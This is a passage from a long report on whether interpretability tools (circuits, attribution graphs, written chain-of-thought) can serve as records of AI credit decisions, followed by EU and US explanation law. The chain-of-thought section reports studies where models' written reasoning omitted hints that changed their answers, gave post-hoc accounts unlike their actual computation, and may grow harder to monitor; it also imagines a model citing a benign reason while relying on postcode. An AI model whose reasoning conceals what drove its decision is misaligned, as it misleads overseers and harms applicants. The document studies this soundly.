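More data would not remove all the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues distinguish unstable estimates, which better methods might improve, from non-identifiability, where several explanations fit the evidence no matter how much is collected. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on might check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. It might instead check whether only the first input is on or only the second is. Both procedures give the same answer for every input.

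Looking inside the network did not settle which procedure it follows in a 2025 study by the same group. The researchers trained networks on logical functions like this one, keeping them small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The researchers also started with a procedure and looked for it inside the network. Several incompatible procedures passed the field's standard intervention tests, and one procedure could match different parts of the same network. Makou and colleagues note that the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

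A bank could respond by setting a lower standard for a circuit, such as predicting the model's outputs or showing how to change them. Several circuits can meet such a standard, so the bank could truthfully record that a circuit reproduces the model's output on these applications, but not that it is how the model works.

### Turning circuits into filed statements

Two analysts could find different circuits and still write the same sentence about them. That matters in the European Union, where providers of high-risk AI systems have to file technical documentation on how those systems reach decisions. In August 2026, a researcher published a study of whether a second analyst would write the same sentence as the first.

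The study used GPT-2 small and the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The researcher identified seven choices in the analysis, including the evaluation metric and the random seed, and took every option from published software. Combining the options gave 15,840 specifications, each a complete procedure that a competent analyst might defend. A fixed program then converted each circuit into a structured statement for the technical documentation, including the circuit's size and the layers it occupied. The researcher registered the plan publicly before running the main experiment.

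Only 7,561 specifications produced a statement. Among these, 73.2% of pairs produced different statements, and the most common statement came from 41.1% of specifications. The circuits themselves had a median overlap of 4%. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential of the seven choices, lowered the share of differing pairs only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement was about size. When the researcher removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still differed. At each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs differed, but circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all produced the same statement. Agreement about where a circuit of 10,000 connections lies means little, because it contains almost a third of the network and even random circuits that large all produced a single statement.

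For circuits of up to 200 connections, statements about discovered circuits varied less than statements about random ones, so discovery picks up something real about the model. With 10 connections, for example, 45% of pairs differed for discovered circuits and 73% for random ones. From 500 to 2,000 connections, however, statements about random circuits varied less, probably because a large random sample spreads over the layers in much the same way every time.

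The study covers one small model and one task. More than half the specifications failed to produce a statement, and failures were more common for some metrics than others, so those that succeeded are not a balanced sample. The software also lacked some defensible methods. Adding them might lower the 73.2% figure, since they might mostly agree with the most common statement, so the researcher shouldn't call it a lower bound on the basis of their absence. At publication, the researcher had registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, a model with a different architecture, but had not yet run it.

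### A test for whether a statement can be filed

The researcher also proposes a test called the filability criterion. The party filing a statement lists every reasonable specification, with a citation for each option, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It runs them all and calculates

π* = (number of specifications that give the commonest statement) / (number that give any statement)

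The statement passes if π* ≥ 1 − α, where α is the share of dissent the regulator will tolerate. Suppose the bank runs ten specifications, of which six place the circuit in the early layers and four in the late ones. Then π* is 60%, and 24 of the 45 pairs of specifications, or 53%, disagree. If the regulator tolerates 10% dissent, the bank cannot file either statement. In the study, π* was 41.1%, so the most common statement would have passed only if the regulator had tolerated 59% dissent.

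This proposal is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right. The bank must also report how many specifications failed and how often pairs of statements differed, which makes it harder to file one convenient result. But the bank still chooses the specifications, so it could leave out published methods that give awkward answers. A vague statement would also pass easily. For example, "The circuit includes components in several layers" might be true under every specification but useless to a court.

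All the methods could miss the same backup component, so their agreement is not evidence of faithfulness either. The criterion would be stronger if it first excluded circuits that fail a preset standard for reproducing the model's outputs. The smallest circuits in the study were right about 51% of the time, roughly the same as guessing between the two names in a sentence. An analyst who saw that result would have little reason to file a statement about such a circuit, but the circuit counts as much as any other in π*.

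### Whether different circuits are one mechanism

The opposing view is that this variation is mostly harmless. Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation.

The researchers tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. Each prompt contains a sequence of unrelated words, such as A B C D, and later repeats A B C. The model should continue with D. The researchers sorted words into four groups by how common they were in the training data and added a fifth, mixed group. They ran ACDC three times per group on each model, drawing new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

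In the largest model, two circuits for the same group of words overlapped by only 0.385 on average, and circuits for different groups overlapped by 0.366. The circuits for rare words were also larger in most models. Someone who compared only the lists of connections might conclude that the models handled rare and common words differently.

However, the circuit found for one group of words mostly worked on the other groups too. Connections that ACDC selected for only one group improved accuracy on the other groups 81–97% as much as on that group. The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts from different groups. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, which suggests that these models represented the answer in the same way for rare and common words.

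To check that these tests could detect a difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks on a task with two rules. The first word of the prompt determined whether the network had to copy an answer from the prompt or recall one it had memorised. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore tell two mechanisms apart, at least in networks designed to have two.

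The researcher behind the August study replied with a measure of agreement from Makou and colleagues' own work. If the circuits were interchangeable, they should get the same prompts right and the same prompts wrong. Pairs of circuits in the August study agreed on 60% of prompts in this sense, but circuits with similar accuracy will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

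The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The result was 0.015, so knowing which prompts one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would get right.

This shows that the circuits in the August study were not interchangeable, but it is weak evidence that the model has many mechanisms. The smallest circuits barely did the task, and guesses don't correlate. The largest were right about 95% of the time, so kappa depended on whether a few errors fell on the same prompts. By contrast, nearly all of Makou and colleagues' circuits for the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. But when they used a faster, approximate method to find circuits of the same size, accuracy in those models fell to between 2% and 15%.

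The same correction weakens one of Makou and colleagues' results. They report that in the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. Their circuits were right about 88–96% of the time, and circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The evidence for a single mechanism therefore comes from the swaps and from how well the circuits transferred, though transfer was imperfect. In the largest model, circuits for rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits for common words being smaller.

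Makou and colleagues have the better evidence about mechanisms, though only for two simple tasks and one family of models. They also repeated the main tests on verb agreement, with similar results. But if, as they conclude, many circuits carry out one computation, a filed list of one circuit's connections is largely a record of which circuit the analyst happened to find. They advise against treating a single circuit as uniquely identifying the mechanism, and recommend doing at least three runs and keeping the connections that appear in most of them.

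A description of the computation may be safer to file than a list of parts. For the copying task, "the model finds the earlier occurrence and repeats the word that followed it" fits all the circuits. The bank would still have to test such a description on varied inputs, because circuits that match on one applicant can differ on another. In the earlier example, a circuit containing only component A and one containing only component B both reproduce the refusal of an applicant with high card balances and many recent credit applications, but they produce different outputs for an applicant with only one of those problems.

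### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof of stability instead of a measurement. The procedure deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs a discovery method on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component or connection if the method reliably selects it in more than a share τ of runs, and rejects it if the method reliably leaves it out in more than a share τ of runs. The rest are undecided, and the final circuit omits them.

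The theorem states that, with 99.9% confidence, a decision to keep or reject stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. For photographs, the researchers mostly used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula then gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. With larger datasets they reached 59 examples, but the formula shows that this requires deleting about 99% of the data in every run.

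In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits did the name and year tasks as accurately as ordinary circuits and used 38–75% fewer connections. Requiring stability therefore didn't reduce accuracy on these tasks, and the shorter lists of connections would be easier for an examiner to check.

The guarantee covers only the choice of examples. If one analyst measures probabilities and another measures logits, each could obtain a valid certificate for a different circuit. The procedure can also omit important causes. If the discovery method selects A in half the runs and B in the other half, the procedure leaves both undecided, and the certified circuit contains neither, although together they account for the refusal.

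Certified circuits can also be unfaithful to the model. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network recognised 7% of the objects, while the certified circuits recognised 94%. The circuits usually gave an answer that the network didn't give, so they fail as an account of what the network did with those photographs. Anani and colleagues count the result as a success because the circuits captured the concept better than the whole network did. The circuits' high score probably came partly from the test, which ran each circuit only on photographs of its own category. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored perfectly.

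### Calls for auditing standards

Lan and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on findings about circuits in medicine or finance until researchers agree on a way to audit them. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of the same mechanism in a neural network. A regulator who had read only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare the results.

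Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that don't fit into papers. The community would turn recurring lessons into short guidelines, such as testing a method on random networks, using several sets of prompts, and reporting cases in which an explanation fails. Biology has a precedent in MIAME, which sets out the minimum researchers must report about experiments measuring gene activity. Lan and colleagues don't want the guidelines to become a checklist for certifying studies as correct, and they think nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested it in practice.

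Their caution seems justified. If a standard prescribed every setting, two analysts would always find the same circuit, but only because they used the same settings, just as two analysts who use the same random seed get the same SHAP scores. A standard that required analysts to report how the circuit changes under other reasonable settings would be more informative.

Lan and colleagues also want a system that links each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. These links would be particularly useful in files that people consult years later. Suppose the bank files a circuit in 2026, and in 2028 researchers discover that its evaluation metric exaggerates the role of some components. An examiner in 2029 could use the links to find every filed statement that relied on the metric. If the bank had kept the model and the applications, the examiner could also rerun the analysis with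 a better metric.

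## Attribution graphs and explanations in words

A circuit summarises how a model handles many prompts, so it can leave out the connection that mattered most in one refusal. An attribution graph maps which parts of the model influenced which others as it produced a single output from a single prompt. This makes it the closest thing interpretability research has produced to a record of why a language model gave a particular output.

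Suppose a bank has a language model read loan applications and write "Decision: refuse" or "Decision: approve". Each attribution graph explains one token of the model's output, which is a word or part of a word, so the bank would want the graph for "refuse". Explaining a whole refusal letter this way would take hundreds of graphs.

### Building a readable substitute

The best-known method comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mainly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

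A language model has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process the information at each token with large sets of neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a list of active neurons hard to read. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. Its units are internal features, and ideally each responds to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. (They have nothing to do with input features such as income.) Training minimises

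Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

where y is the real output of an MLP layer, ŷ is the imitation, and the sum runs over all layers. The number λ sets the trade-off between a close imitation and a short list of active features.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, and an average of about 88 are active per token. The largest for Haiku has 30 million, with about 235 active. The average error in imitating the MLP outputs was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku. When the researchers replaced all the 18-layer model's MLP layers with the transcoder, the modified model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so easy tokens didn't inflate this figure.

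A substitute that is right half the time can't explain a particular decision, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record its attention patterns (how much weight it gives each token when processing another), and hold them fixed. They also fix the numbers that rescale the model's internal values. Then they add error terms equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong. The corrected substitute gives exactly the original output on this prompt, but that is no evidence that it works the same way, because the error terms would force a match however bad the transcoder was.

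### Tracing one answer

With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

effect of s on t = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is how active feature s is and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. These effects are the arrows of the graph, and the arrows that arrive at a feature add up to its total input.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it completed the sentence with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

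In a hypothetical example without the shortcut, "Austin" gets 60% of its input from Texas, 30% from features that trace back entirely to the word "capital", and 10% from error terms. Texas gets 80% of its input from Dallas and 20% from error terms. Dallas then accounts for 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the influence on the answer, "capital" for 30%, and error terms for the other 22%. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced back to the prompt, here 78%. A second measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit for paths that are only partly explained. In one published example, explaining the last word of "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80.

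Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Software removes the least influential features and arrows, and by default keeps the features responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. A researcher then groups the remaining features that have similar roles and names each group, such as "Dallas" and "Texas" in the example.

The graph describes the substitute, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model, which the researchers test by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". In the 18-layer model, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off, averaged over 20 prompts. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their procedure nearly guarantees agreement on direct effects, so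 the informative tests are of effects two or more steps away. They also found that the substitute and the original reacted similarly one layer after a change but increasingly differently over later layers.

### What the graph can't explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. A bank using such graphs to record its decisions couldn't limit itself to the applicants for whom the graphs give satisfying insight.

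Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, which is a serious limitation for explaining decisions. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph for "B" mostly showed that the model had marked option B as the correct answer. It didn't show how the model identified the correct option, because that step depended on the attention patterns. If a bank's prompt ends with "(A) approve (B) refuse", the graph for "B" may also omit the reason for the refusal.

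Error terms can also hide the explanation. In one example, the model refused a disguised request for malware, written with scrambled letters and capitals. Nearly everything the graph showed at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The transcoder probably did badly because such text is rare in its training data, and an unusual loan application might cause a similar problem.

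Graphs normally include only active features, although an inactive feature may help explain an answer. Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. Explaining why the model invented a fact about someone may require knowing why those features were inactive. Similarly, a lending model might refuse an applicant because nothing in the file activated its features for reliable repayment.

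A bank also needs access to the model. In 2025, Anthropic released software for building graphs of popular open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). A bank that rents a closed model would depend on its supplier for the graph, and the supplier may have other priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into readable parts, towards monitoring models and investigating particular incidents of misbehaviour.

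### Where two analysts would diverge

Two analysts with the same model, prompt and answer each have to make at least four choices. The first is the dictionary, the set of features they use to describe the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared dictionaries that differed only in the random seed used for training. For one part of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features. These dictionaries were sparse autoencoders, which are simpler than cross-layer transcoders, so the figure for attribution graphs may be different.

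Explanations can be compatible even when agreement between features is low. One dictionary might have separate features for Texan cities and Texan politics, while a second divides Texas differently, but an analyst using either could write "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin". However, a file that lists features by number is useless to anyone without the same dictionary.

The type of dictionary also affects the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders with an older type that has a separate dictionary for each layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the older type produced a chain of seven features, all for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but the researchers acknowledge that it may hide steps the original model takes.

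Using the model's own neurons would avoid training a dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues found neurons much less readable than transcoder features, but later work is more favourable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that descriptions in terms of MLP neurons can be as compact as those using sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Neurons also suit record-keeping because they are part of the stored model. Two analysts would start from the same units, and the bank wouldn't have to store a dictionary.

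The second choice is how much to remove. Ameisen and colleagues call their default threshold arbitrary. They give these figures for a prompt that the model completes with an acronym:

| Share of influence kept | Features and other nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

An analyst who sets the threshold at 70% keeps about a ninth as many nodes as one who sets it at 95%. If an awkward feature, such as one for the applicant's nationality, has modest influence, the threshold may determine whether it appears in the file.

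Grouping is the third choice, and Ameisen and colleagues call it inherently somewhat subjective. It is also hard to avoid, because individual features are often too specific. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. A bank comparing two refusals might therefore find few features in common even if the model refused both applicants on similar grounds.

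Finally, the analyst has to name the groups. Haiku has a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, but the researchers at first thought it represented any sum ending in 5. They discovered the mistake because they could run the model on every pair of two-digit numbers. Nobody can list every possible loan application, so a wrong label such as "unreliable borrower" might stay in the file permanently.

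### Automatic grouping and naming

A researcher needs one to two hours to group and name the nodes of a graph by hand, which is far too slow for a bank with thousands of refusals to explain. Several teams automated these steps in 2026.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave the language model GPT-5 mini descriptions of the features and asked it to group and name them. They tried this on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, with a state or country as the intermediate step. The software produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two others the relevant features were in the graph but the software missed them, and in one they weren't in the graph. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it.

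This is a good result on an easy task, since everyone already knew which step to look for. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known steps. The software also ignored each feature's location in the model and which features influenced which, so it might group features with different roles.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses more of this information. Its software measures how strongly each token in the prompt affects a neuron and how strongly the neuron affects each possible next token, then groups neurons with similar patterns. One language model proposes descriptions of each group, another tries to predict the group's behaviour from each description, and the software keeps the description that gives the best predictions. On questions about state capitals, predictions from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.774 with what activated the groups, compared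 with 0.779 for descriptions written by people. For the groups' effects on the output, the correlations were 0.812 for the software's descriptions and 0.648 for people's. But a person still chooses the number of groups, and the researchers tested both 16 and 64.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use fixed rules instead. They run the model on a handful of related prompts, record which words activate each feature, and assign it to a group by numerical thresholds. For the Dallas question on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, they compared their groups with a published set made by hand:

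| | By hand | By rules |
|---|---|---|
| Features grouped | 21 | 458 |
| Groups | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness score | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement score | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Successful swaps | 38 of 49 | 40 of 49 |

For the swaps, the researchers took the questions about the other 49 states, suppressed the features for the original state, and amplified the grouped features for Dallas, Texas and Austin. A swap succeeded if the model's answer changed to "Austin". The success rates are optimistic because they tried several strengths and combinations of groups for each swap and counted the best. But random sets of features never succeeded, so both sets of groups clearly capture something real. Still, an intervention test can't determine which grouping to record, because two very different ones passed it about equally often.

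Annotation takes less work when it is automated, but the result is repeatable only under certain conditions. Fixed rules always give the same groups from the same measurements, but a language model writes the related prompts that Birardi and Paulo use, so the bank would have to store those prompts. Patel and colleagues tested only one annotating model. Another model or a later version of the same one might group the features differently. Storing the output preserves one grouping but doesn't show that a second run would produce the same one.

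The low cost still lets a bank measure the disagreement. Patel and colleagues' software costs about five cents for a small graph, so twenty annotations would cost about a dollar, while doing them by hand would take 20 to 40 hours. The bank could vary the annotating model and the threshold, then file only the steps that appear in nearly every version. This wouldn't recover steps that fixed attention or error terms hide from every version.

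### Graphs of links between tokens

Some papers instead use "attribution graph" to mean a map of how tokens in the prompt and in the model's earlier text influenced each later token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposes such a graph for models that write several steps before an answer. Ordinary attribution links the answer directly to the prompt and ignores the steps between.

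Suppose a model reads an application, writes "high risk", and then writes "refuse". An attribution method gives 30% of the credit for "refuse" to the applicant's income and 70% to the words "high risk". It gives 20% of the credit for "high risk" to income and 80% to missed payments. If the credit for "high risk" is passed back to these two inputs, income gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 44% of the credit for "refuse" and missed payments get 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. A method that ignored the words "high risk" would have credited only income.

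Walker and Ewetz report that following these routes improved scores on faithfulness tests by up to 40% on average compared with the direct approach, though the methods used for comparison may have been poor to begin with. The graph also has the weaknesses of the attribution method that supplies its percentages, including dependence on a baseline. Because it contains no internal features, it shows in more detail which inputs mattered but not how the model produced its output.

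### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like a ready-made record of why the model gave that answer. It exists at the time of the decision, takes no extra work to produce, and needs no specialist to interpret it.

The weakest kind of explanation in words is one that a model writes after its answer. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path in Haiku estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method is correct, but it did not match the process in the graph.

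Reasoning written before the answer has a better claim to be a record of the decision, because the model reads its own text as it goes on, so the text can affect the answer. If two runs produce different reasoning and the same refusal, the texts may reflect real differences between the runs, unlike two SHAP lists for one output. But the text may omit something that affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so longer reasoning isn't necessarily more complete.

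These percentages don't apply directly to loan decisions, because the hints were artificial and the models could use them without writing anything down. When a task is too hard for a model to do without written steps, it has to write down more of the important reasoning.

Newer models depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect signs of trouble: how well models reason without writing, and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing, while reinforcement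 learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. The researchers expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

These 2026 findings don't include a rate of omission, so they don't show whether a current model would mention the hints more or less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. They do suggest that a bank shouldn't assume the next version will fix the problem. Text used as a record also has to meet a higher standard than text used for monitoring. Someone watching for fraud may need only one suspicious sentence, but an applicant needs to know that the text hasn't left out the main reason.

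### A rationale as a justification

The written reasoning may be worth filing even if it doesn't describe what caused the answer. Nobody checks the written reasons of judges and officials against their brain activity, but those reasons are still useful because other people can test them. An applicant can show that a stated fact is wrong, and a court can decide whether the facts support the refusal under the bank's policy. Giving reasons also commits the bank to treating similar cases alike. If it refuses one person for having a credit history of under two years, it has to explain why it accepted others with equally short histories.

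This argument is sound for the justification question, but it works only if the bank reconsiders the application when the stated reason turns out to be false, rather than asking the model for another reason. Someone also has to compare the reasons across many cases, since a model can write a plausible rationale for almost any single refusal.

The argument fails when the purpose is to discover what the model relied on. Suppose a model relies on an applicant's postcode to refuse credit but writes that the credit history is too short. If the history is short and the policy allows refusal on that ground, the rationale would survive an appeal. Yet the model might have accepted the same applicant with a different postcode, so the rationale could conceal discrimination.

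The bank can truthfully file the text as what the model wrote before it answered. If a loan officer checks it against the application and the lending policy and adopts it, the bank can also file it as its own justification. To claim that the short credit history made the model refuse, the bank would have to run the model again with a longer history and everything else unchanged. It would need several runs, because a language model's answer can vary from one to the next.

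## What laws require to be explained and kept

Laws limit a lender's choice over what to tell a refused applicant and how long to keep the file. In the European Union, the lender's main duties come from data protection law and the AI Act, and in the United States from credit law. Colorado will add more duties in January 2027. These laws don't mention SHAP, circuits or attribution graphs, so the lender has to work out whether its software's output complies.

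### The European right to an explanation

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone who is subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects, such as a refusal of credit, can ask the controller for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller is the organisation that decides how to use their personal data. This right may not apply if a loan officer really considers the case before refusing.

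The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this information must include in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score showed very good credit standing, so it could hardly be the reason for the refusal.

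An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have had to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

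The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, which rules out a complex formula or a detailed account of every step. It must also let her see which of her data the agency used. The controller must explain the system even when it is complex.

The court also suggested that, for profiling like CK's, a national court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. In the D × H example, a bank could tell the applicant that one fewer search or one less month of debt would have reversed the refusal. The court did not specify which changes a controller should report, so a bank could still choose to report the least embarrassing ones.

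The words "actually applied" matter most for a record of why an AI decided. If the agency's real assessment differed from the one it sent CK, it has to explain the real one. Similarly, a bank that explains an old decision by running the application through its current model may be describing a procedure it never applied to that applicant, since retraining can change the reasons without changing the score.

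Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets excused it from telling CK more. The CJEU ruled that a controller who makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests case by case. An Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

Law firms have summarised the judgment differently. Taylor Wessing (2025) writes that controllers must provide detailed information on data and formulas, while CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) advises companies to explain the algorithm rather than disclose it. CMS is closer to what the court held, although a judge or regulator may still need the formula. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* gives more emphasis to the power of courts and authorities to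 obtain trade secrets, and predicts a significant impact on organisations that use AI for automated decisions.

The judgment doesn't give applicants a way to check whether an explanation is true. The Austrian court had asked whether they must be able to, and the CJEU answered only that they can check their own data under another part of Article 15. A judge who receives the formula in confidence could check more, but only if the bank still has the version that made the decision. The GDPR sets no minimum period for keeping a model or an explanation, and its general rule is that controllers should delete personal data they no longer need.

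### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must write the technical documentation described in Annex IV and keep it available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation covers the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, the relevance of its parameters, the tests, and later changes. It should also include an assessment of the technical measures users need to interpret the system's outputs.

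The documentation required by Annex IV describes a system, not individual decisions. It could help answer the justification question, because it must give the reasons for design choices. It could also include a circuit, which is the use the filability criterion was designed for. But Annex IV doesn't require circuits, and a provider could describe the general logic of a neural network without identifying any of its internal components.

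High-risk systems must also record events automatically in logs. Providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Banks keep them as part of their records under financial services law. The logs are meant for spotting risks and monitoring the system. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a lender's log needn't contain the full application or an attribution. A reader in 2029 might therefore have a thorough description of the system but no record of how it handled a particular applicant.

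Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision seriously affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, so a fully automated refusal would normally fall under the GDPR.

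The main elements of a bank's decision presumably include the 20% limit and anything a loan officer added, but an attribution of the risk estimate covers neither.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that score borrowers, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

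It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* treats the right to an explanation as in force while the record-keeping duties are postponed, which produces its sixteen-month gap. This reading has some support, because Article 86 is outside the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. But the rule that classifies lending systems as high-risk is in that chapter, and until that rule applies there may be no systems for Article 86 to cover. Leaseurope's summary fits this second reading better, since it gives December 2027 as the date from which the provisions for high-risk systems apply. A cautious bank would answer requests for explanations now, especially as the GDPR already requires it to explain fully automated refusals.

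### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

The American rules are older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't simply say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards.

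The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets these rules in its *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, and following the commentary in good faith protects lenders from civil liability. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of the applicant's car. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable even though it doesn't tell the applicant whether the period was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

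Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, but the CFPB describes two acceptable ones. Both suit a scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. In this invented example, the two comparisons produce different top reasons:

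| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Card balances | 20 | 24 | 4 | 35 | 15 |

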